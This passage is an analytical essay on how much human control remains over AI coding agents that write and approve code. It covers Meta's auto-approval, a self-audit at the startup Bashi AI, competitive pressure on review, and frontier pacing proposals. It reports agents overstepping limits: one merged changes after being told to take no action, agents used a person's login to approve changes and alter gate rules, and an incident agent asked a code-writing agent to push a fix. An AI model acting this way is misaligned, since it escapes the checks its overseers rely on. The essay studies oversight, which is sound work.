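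PyTorch's *AI Agents* gives a small example of this. The maintainer Edward Yang found Claude "overly aggressive" as a code reviewer, and in October he wrote guidance for it on when a problem should block a change. He objected to the quality of Claude's judgment and responded by rewriting the criterion.

A less favorable view is that the volume of code keeps forcing the limits looser, and engineers only ratify the change. When the review queue grows, someone proposes a higher threshold. If nothing breaks, the higher threshold stays, agents write more code, and the queue grows again. Adams and colleagues argue that firms can relax cautious thresholds step by step as confidence grows, and the only general threshold change they report was a loosening. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Anthropic's Claude Code team is optimizing for "the minimum amount of human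 review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents."

That aim would also require the team to restore human review if incidents rose. But it doesn't account for harms that never lead to a revert or an incident, such as code that nobody on the team understands any longer. Engineers learn a codebase partly by reviewing each other's work, and the people who choose the exclusions need that knowledge too. Adams and colleagues judge that Meta has lost little of it to automatic review so far, but say that this may not hold as automatic review covers more changes.

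The evidence supports the view that engineers keep control over which changes go unread. Meta's engineers wrote detailed exclusions, and RADAR blocks a runbook whose changes cause trouble. The evidence is weaker that they control how much goes unread overall. The best sign of that control would be an organization that tightened its general threshold while its queue was growing, but Adams and colleagues describe none. The volume of changes also depends on managers, who decide how many agents to run and how much output to ask for, so they may in effect be setting the threshold without ever discussing it.

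### Who can stop a change, and who can answer for it

People usually choose the kind of job by writing the runbook, and RACER proposes the code. But one mode of RACER finds problems on code-quality dashboards, creates its own tasks and assigns the reviewers. Engineers set most of the approval criterion, but the risk score is built to predict production incidents, so a kind of harm that Meta doesn't record as an incident may have little effect on the score.

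After RADAR accepts a change, people can refuse it during the delay before it lands, revert it afterwards, or shut off its runbook. Each of these takes little effort for a single change, but going back to human review would take much more work. On a day with 25,000 reviews, RADAR would approve about 15,000 changes. Reading them at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours, or a full day's work for 156 people. Going back becomes less realistic the longer Meta relies on RADAR.

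Engineers can also work around an automated gate. *Policy-based auto-approval*, a summary of the retailer Zalando's account by the consultancy VirtusLab, says that Zalando's engineers split their changes into smaller ones to get past a model that classifies changes by risk. A limit on the risk of each change then no longer limits the risk of the work as a whole.

The tracing condition is easiest to meet when an engineer wrote or closely read the change. At the software company Intercom, AI alone approves 19.2% of changes, but the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and remains accountable for it, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Any engineer there can ask for a human review. With a runbook, the person who wrote the prompt probably understands the type of edit but may never have seen the specific edit that broke something. Putting that person's name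 on the approval wouldn't change this.

Respondents to the LeadDev survey were asked who is accountable for how code behaves when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of these respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

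## Bashi AI's approvals with no record of who decided

When RADAR approves a change at Meta, the company knows that software approved it. At Bashi AI, a London startup, approvals that agents submitted are recorded under a person's name, and nobody can now tell which of them that person had decided on. Manji (2026), the startup's technical lead, reports the problem in *Who Approved This?* He audited his own three-person engineering team in October.

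Bashi AI builds software that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a credit memo for an analyst. Agents running on Claude Code built much of it. Manji configured his agents with written briefs and files of standing corrections for later sessions to read. The agents were changing the product's code, but a firm that stores its prompts alongside its code could use the same approvals for both.

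### What an approval is supposed to prove

An approval gate makes it harder for a careless or malicious person to change a product alone. SLSA's *Source*, a specification for protecting source code, reserves its highest level for projects where two "trusted persons", defined as humans, agree to every change to protected code. An organization may exempt automation, but only by giving it a separate role with explicitly defined tasks.

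Auditors look for a similar separation. Bashi AI's prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents, so the company was preparing for SOC 2, a common audit of how firms safeguard customers' data. Under the audit's criteria, a company should authorize, test and approve changes in a controlled way. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, separating duties is critical so that nobody can approve or test their own work. The criteria don't require a second reviewer, but Manji's team chose to use approval by someone other than a change's author as its evidence.

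The team kept its code on GitHub, which records the account that approved a change, the exact version it approved, and the time. An auditor who sees two different accounts infers that a second person examined the change. That inference fails if an account can be used without its owner's involvement.

### Agents with a person's login

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, including one that reviewed the engineers' changes and another that merged finished work. No session had its own GitHub account, so Manji's sessions used his login and the engineers' sessions used theirs. When an engineer submitted a change, one of Manji's sessions reviewed it and then approved it as Manji, usually through a script that first confirmed that the automated tests had passed. This met GitHub's requirement for an approval from an account other than the author's.

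The study covers all 786 changes merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. To find out which actions agents had taken, Manji searched about 2,240 saved agent session files for commands that approved or merged a change, and matched each command to an event in GitHub's records. Claude Code deletes its session files after about 30 days, so the session evidence begins on September 14. Manji checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error. He also recalculated whether the final version of each change had a valid approval and a passing test before it was merged, and he surveyed the other two engineers.

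From October 3, all 263 merges by non-bot accounts into the main branch, the shared version of the code, passed the gate. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried an agent's mark. The gate did not cover some merges made earlier or elsewhere. From September 28, when the team began working under the rule, Manji's account approved 86 changes, and an agent submitted the approval each time.

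Manji had made some of those decisions himself and had a session pass them on. He left others to sessions he had told to review the code adversarially. He kept no record of which decisions he had made himself. Nobody can therefore establish who accepted each of the 71 changes, but the approvals are not evidence that nobody looked at them.

For a change that went through Manji's account, GitHub's records and the saved sessions together establish the following:

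| Step | What the evidence establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | Whether it carries an agent's mark, and which session submitted it | How much of it an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | That a model reviewed it | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account, the version, the time and the session | Nothing |
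| Merging it | The account, and the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

Tracing requires that whoever approved a change understood it, and nobody can check this without knowing who decided. Suppose an agent at the shoe shop adds the sentence about faulty goods to the returns assistant's prompt, and a second agent approves it with the manager's login. By spring, refund costs have doubled, and the owner asks who approved the new rule. The record shows the manager's name and the time of approval. The manager may have read the sentence and thought it fair, or may have told the agent to deal with whatever came in that week. If the manager can't remember, the owner can't find out whether anyone considered the cost.

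Manji is accountable for the arrangement whether or not he made each decision, because he set it up and the approvals carry his name. But a client who asks why a particular change was acceptable needs an answer from someone who thought about that change. The missing record also matters where Manji did decide, because tracking must be verifiable and an outsider cannot verify it without a record.

### Why larger studies can miss this

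Borrowed logins are hard to see in public data. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 changes made with five AI coding tools, mostly in mid-2025. Automated accounts both started and merged fewer than 0.1% of them, which suggests that people kept nearly all the authority to accept changes. Chung and Hassan warn that the logs record who carried out a merge but not who decided on it, and that a 30-second approval looks the same in them as a careful review.

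Their method treats an account as human unless GitHub labels it a bot or its name contains a word such as "claude" or "bot", so it would presumably have counted every merge through Manji's login as a person's. Agents may therefore have more authority than such counts suggest, though we can't tell from the public record how much more.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes in public projects. Only AI reviewed 59% of the rest. Human-written changes often went unreviewed too. In projects that had both kinds of change, 35% of the human-written ones and 29% of the AI-written ones had no review. Among the changes that were reviewed, a person had reviewed 47% of the human-written ones and 42% of the AI-written ones.

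### When the engineers' reviews mattered

An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges at Bashi AI. Manji's sessions had submitted 185 of those changes, so in most cases the engineer was approving an agent's work. Agents helped with these approvals too. One engineer, whom Manji calls E1, has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then reads their findings and the exact text of the review, and decides whether to post it. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, E1 gave a rating of 3 out of 5 and the other engineer, E2, gave a 4.

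Both said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code itself. Once, a test that had passed in the automated system failed in three of five runs on E1's own machine. E1 called the pass "green by luck", and the fix went in before the merge. E2 found it useful to try boundary values, the extreme inputs where code often breaks. Reviews added little when E2 read a change in isolation, "like a model would", or when E1 re-approved code that hadn't changed.

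These answers give some support to the optimistic argument. The engineers were most useful when they brought in facts that the agents hadn't considered, which is a better reason to keep the engineers than their reading speed. But a reviewer who only checks an agent's findings may miss the same things the agent did.

A reviewer's good judgment can also have no effect if the gate can't take it into account. E1 approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were soon merged without the fix. E1 later submitted the fix for one of them separately. By the counterfactual test, E1 could have stopped the changes by refusing to approve them, but attaching a condition did not change what the company merged. Manji now recommends that reviewers put conditions in a formal request for changes,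 because the gate counts an approval in full regardless of any conditions written in it.

### Separate identities and a record of decisions

Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own identities. That isn't enough, because on GitHub an account with permission to submit changes can also review them. So he also suggests naming people as owners of the code and requiring an owner's approval. Agents could still comment and approve, but their approvals wouldn't count. A firm that wants software to approve some changes can allow it openly. GitHub's assistant, Copilot, approves changes under its own name, and administrators can choose which files it may approve.

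The second remedy is a record of who decided. An agent's note saying "Manji approved this" proves little, because the agent could write it whether or not Manji had approved the change. The record has to come through a channel that agents can't use, such as an approval that Manji submits from an account no agent can enter. The 71 merges took place over two weeks, about five a day, so submitting the approvals himself would have taken minutes. Reading the changes properly would have taken far longer, and no identity system can make anyone do that. But a separate account would at least establish that a person had accepted each change and could be asked about it.

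Teams also need to say what an approval means. At Bashi AI, E1's approval meant E1 had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that E1 had read every line. Kerner reports that only 14% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

Manji's third remedy is to deny agents permission to change the settings that govern them. Agents had used his login to change the gate's rules. Removing that permission would stop them even if they disregarded their instructions. Written instructions alone gave little protection. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes anyway. Of the 45 standing corrections the agents received between September 21 and October 8, 35 existed only as text, with no mechanism to enforce them.

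Anthropic learned the same thing from an agent that investigates incidents and has no permission to change code. Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that after a model upgrade, the agent asked another agent that could change code to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Anthropic now recommends giving every agent a single-purpose identity with as few permissions as possible. It logs each automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and people review a sample, weighted toward riskier changes. Clinton, whose company sells coding agents, doesn't report how often those reviewers disagree with the software, which would be the best sign of whether the sampling amounts to control.

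Government guidance is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to help access systems tell agents from people. They described it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and asked the public how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization, the link that Bashi AI had lost.

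Bashi AI had not yet applied its own main remedies when Manji finished writing. Three days after the study period ended, agents still used his login. He planned to give them separate identities before the audit, so nobody knows yet how well separate identities work there.

### What a self-audit can establish

The study describes one small company over a short time, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record. He also manages both engineers he surveyed, so they may have softened their answers. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing, though Manji says he checked every figure. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the company won't release the session files, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The files came only from Manji's computer, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' 259 approvals.

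Still, a company approaching an audit has little reason to invent a finding like this one. The basic problem can arise at a company of any size where agents use people's logins, though how common it is remains unknown.

Manji set the priorities, and agents proposed most of the changes. The team required a passing test and an approval from another account, but left each reviewer to decide what deserved approval. Engineers accepted most changes with agents' help, but nobody can say who accepted 71 of the changes. Reviewers could refuse changes but seldom did, requesting revisions to 18 of the 344 merged from September 28. E1 and E2 could probably explain the changes they tested, and Manji could explain how he delegated approvals, but possibly nobody understood some of the 71 well enough to answer for them.

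By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to read their approvals as his own unless the company explains otherwise, and he plans to disclose that agents submitted them. The company can still reverse any of those code changes, but it can't determine who accepted them.

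## Competition between firms

A firm that takes the time to read every change properly, which Bashi AI may not have done, could fall behind a rival that doesn't. If that happens across an industry, human review could mostly disappear without anyone intending it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without assuming that AI will suddenly become much more capable or that AI systems will conspire against people. They start from the observation that economies, cultures and states produce more or less what people want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need people to do the work and the thinking. They think it is easy to underrate the importance of this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

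Engineers have influence over their employer because it depends on their work. A company that needs 50 engineers to run its product has to give some weight to what they will refuse to build. If models can do most of the work, the company can manage without the engineers who object. Kulveit and colleagues expect that even socially harmful industries would easily find competent AI workers.

They also expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use. Firms that keep strict human oversight would then "likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage" and would have to copy their rivals or shrink. Managers could therefore give up review even if they still see value in it, because they believe their firm can't keep it and stay competitive.

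Expecting automation can speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms stop investing in human skills they expect to automate. A firm that plans to have software review its code next year has little reason to teach a junior engineer to do it this year. If the software then reviews code badly, the firm may have nobody who can do it instead.

If the argument is right, competition weakens control even where engineers direct their own systems. An engineer at the shoe shop can set its assistant to send every complaint about faulty goods to staff. But if the shop loses market share to shops whose assistants refuse such complaints, most customers will end up with an assistant that refuses their complaints, whatever that engineer thought. Someone would still have chosen each configuration for a reason, but how common each one became would depend on how fast the firms using it grew.

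### What selection needs

Competition can select against human review only if firms differ in how much they review and their success depends on that difference. The differences must also last long enough to affect results, or other firms must copy them.

Firms clearly differ in how closely people review AI-written code. PyTorch expects its maintainers to read every line an AI writes for them, while Meta lets some agents' changes through unread. But much of the variation may lie inside organizations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A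 few prolific contributors may therefore account for most of the gap. A difference that exists within all firms gives competition no basis for selecting between them.

Firms are also copying automatic approval, which has spread beyond a few large companies and is now a setting that any GitHub administrator can switch on. The last condition is the least certain, because a shoe shop's growth depends on its shoes, prices and advertising, and the hours its engineers spend reading prompts may make no visible difference.

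### How much growth an error wipes out

The following numbers are invented. Two firms start at the same size. One skips human review and grows 3% a month, and the other reviews everything and grows 2%. After t months, the ratio of their sizes is

(1.03 / 1.02)^t

After 36 months, the faster firm has 1.42 times as many customers as the slower one, or about 59% of their joint market. It then loses 30% of its customers because of an error that nobody reviewed. The ratio falls to 1.42 × 0.7 ≈ 0.99, which leaves the faster firm slightly behind.

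More generally, if an error costs the faster firm a share L of its customers, it stays ahead only if (1.03/1.02)^t × (1 − L) is greater than 1. Solving for t gives the number of months of faster growth that one error wipes out. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a firm that gains only a quarter of a percentage point a month by skipping review:

| Customers lost to one error | Months of lead lost, 3% against 2% | Months of lead lost, 2.25% against 2% |
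|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 43 |
| 30% | 37 | 146 |
| 50% | 71 | 283 |

The outcome depends on how much review slows growth, how many customers an error drives away, and how often such errors happen. If the careless firm grows 3% a month and the careful firm 2%, the careless firm wins in the long run as long as it loses 30% of its customers less often than about once every 37 months. This assumes that the careful firm never makes such an error. In practice reviewers miss some errors too, so only the errors that review would have caught count against the careless firm.

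Managers may copy a practice before its harm becomes visible. Suppose each firm without review has a 5% chance each month of an error that loses it 30% of its customers. Such a firm would make this error about once every 20 months, often enough to fall behind careful rivals in the long run. After a year, though, 54% of these firms would have had no error, and each of those would be 12% larger than a careful rival. A manager looking for a practice to copy would see mostly successes.

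The calculation also counts only the firm's own losses. If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses refunds and the customers accept the refusal, the shop loses nothing, so L is zero even though the customers lost money they were owed.

### A company that ordered double the output

Pressure to produce more can reduce review even when it doesn't come from a particular rival. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

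Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after the start and adjust for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. For example, if one developer's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be a rise of about 18% (1.30/1.10).

The company got close to its target in the tenth month. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, though the size varies with the statistical method and developers chose when to start using AI. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rise.

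Human review did not keep pace with the number of changes, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of changes without human review rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11). People wrote comments on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the share of changes with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

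The officer's target didn't mention review, so engineers could pursue it in good faith while reading less and less of each other's work. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that late in the period the company deliberately began letting software approve some changes. The study by He and colleagues covered a single firm and did not measure its sales or growth, so it can't show that rivals forced the decision or that the firm benefited commercially. Other companies have made similar demands. The study mentions Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of its staff, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Those demands spread the use of AI, but engineers could meet them while the firm kept its reviewers.

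The share of changes that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. The number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but total output rose faster.

Engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and find undoing it easier than patching it. The revert rate therefore leaves out faults that surface years later, faults that somebody quietly repairs, and code that works but nobody can maintain. Engineers may also notice fewer faults when fewer people read the code. They have no reason to revert a change that works as intended, even if the company should never have made it. If the shoe shop deployed a prompt that refused refunds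 for split boots and costs fell, its revert rate would stay at zero.

He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A firm could adopt these practices immediately, but whether it could keep them up against competitors depends on the quantities in the growth example. Critics of the disempowerment argument give reasons to think several of those quantities favor careful firms.

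### Slow organizations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced.

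The software company's experience gives them some support. It paid for AI tools with no per-person limit and still needed ten months to approach its target. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

Slow change could prevent the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, not just postpone it. If old code and old habits reduce the extra growth from skipping review to a quarter of a percentage point a month, a single error that drives away 30% of a firm's customers would erase about twelve years of that extra growth. A firm that kept reviewing could then stay ahead even if such errors were rare.

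This reply is weaker when review is the bottleneck, because firms try to remove bottlenecks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review overtook human review within months of the order, well before output doubled. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every bottleneck either. They ask how drug trials could become faster, and a firm could likewise ask how to speed up its engineers' approvals.

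### Customers, courts and regulators

Outsiders can also penalize firms for weak control. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that adoption lags where safety matters, citing the failure of a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic. Hospitals have good reason to consider such a failure when they evaluate the next product.

How well this works depends on whether anyone detects the harm. Suppose the shoe shop saves $120 each time its assistant wrongly refuses a refund. If one refused customer in 50 complains to a regulator, and each complaint costs the shop $5,000, a refusal costs $100 on average and the shop still profits. If one in 40 complains, the average cost is $125, and the shop is better off fixing the assistant. A small difference in how many customers realize they were wronged can therefore decide whether the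 shop has any commercial reason to listen to an engineer who objects.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that regulators will keep up. Employers must pay payroll taxes and obey labor law for human staff, but have few equivalent duties for AI systems. Firms that grow by using AI can also spend some of the proceeds on influencing the rules. The European Union's decision to delay its human-oversight requirements may be sensible, but until they apply, firms have one less reason to pay for oversight.

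### Limits that rivals share

A firm that fears it will fall behind if it is careful has a reason to want its rivals to be careful too. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

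In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. The company says that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders still praise competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They seem to want firms to compete within a shared limit on AI capability, so that no firm gains an advantage by being the least careful.

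OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words (or pieces of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. Better models score lower. Pachocki concedes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is a modest sign that a company will give up some advantage for the sake of an agreement on safety.

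Anthropic answered on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's scale, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

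Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's related concern that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

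Competitors could agree on a limit and keep competing on whatever it doesn't cover, much as an optimizer can raise an agent's score from a judge without improving the agent. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without a check, each developer has to trust rivals that would gain by cheating.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress and warns that commercial incentives can produce "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) responds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing about the incentives but objecting to letting the industry police itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also protect the leader's position. The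 warning could still be true, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit.

Amodei has since moved some way toward outside enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and he proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's list of these principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) includes evaluators who work inside AI companies with an employee's access, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such evaluators could do much of the checking that OpenAI's proposal leaves open.

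These limits would bind the companies that train the most advanced models. They would hardly help an engineer at a firm that rents one, since the shoe shop could deploy a prompt no one had read, whatever the ceiling on perplexity. For such firms, customers' demands for security audits may come closer to a shared limit. For example, a rival that wanted Bashi AI's prospective clients would probably need an audit too.

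### Refusals that cost money

Competition rewards some human judgment. A firm gains by keeping an engineer who catches faults that software misses, as one of Bashi AI's reviewers did with the test that had passed by luck. Firms also have a commercial reason to rely on people where evaluators are poor, as they were for many of the teams that configured agents by hand in 2025.

But some judgment exists to stop a firm from doing something profitable. In another invented example, a reviewer costs the shoe shop $6,000 a month in pay and delay, catches faults that would have cost it $9,000, and refuses changes that would have earned it $5,000 at its customers' expense. The shop is $2,000 a month worse off than with no reviewer (9,000 − 6,000 − 5,000). If it keeps the reviewer to look for faults but takes away the power to refuse changes, it is $3,000 a month better off than with no reviewer.

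The firm's most profitable choice is therefore to keep the reviewer but overrule their refusals. A survey would still find a skilled person reading every change and improving the product. But by the counterfactual test, the reviewer would only be executing the firm's decisions whenever profit and conscience conflicted. OpenAI's testers were in roughly this position in April 2025, when the company valued their work but launched the flattering update despite their doubts.

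The calculation changes if a refusal loses money only at first. The $5,000 may come from customers who will leave within a year, once they work out what happened. Refusing the change is then good business, and a firm that looks a year ahead will not take away the reviewer's power. Amodei hopes to make such cases more common by getting AI companies to compete on safety. OpenAI shelved a more capable model in September 2026, which shows that a company under heavy competition can refuse a release, though the events of that month meant that releasing the model would have hurt the company too.

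Firms can also survive for a long time without choosing the most profitable option. In the growth example, the faster firm takes almost six years to become twice the size of the careful one. During that time, an owner who accepts slower growth could protect a reviewer's refusals, and legislators could change the rules. A hired manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's growth has less freedom, and may stop protecting the refusals long before a rival takes any customers.

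Reviewers have the least power to stop a change when it stays profitable and the people it harms never find out. A borrower who could have afforded the 12-month plan may leave the conversation pleased with a 36-month one and never learn how much more it cost. Such borrowers won't complain, switch banks or sue, so competition gives the bank no reason to listen to an engineer who objects on their behalf. To stop the change, the engineer would need a law, a binding agreement among lenders, or an owner willing to earn less.
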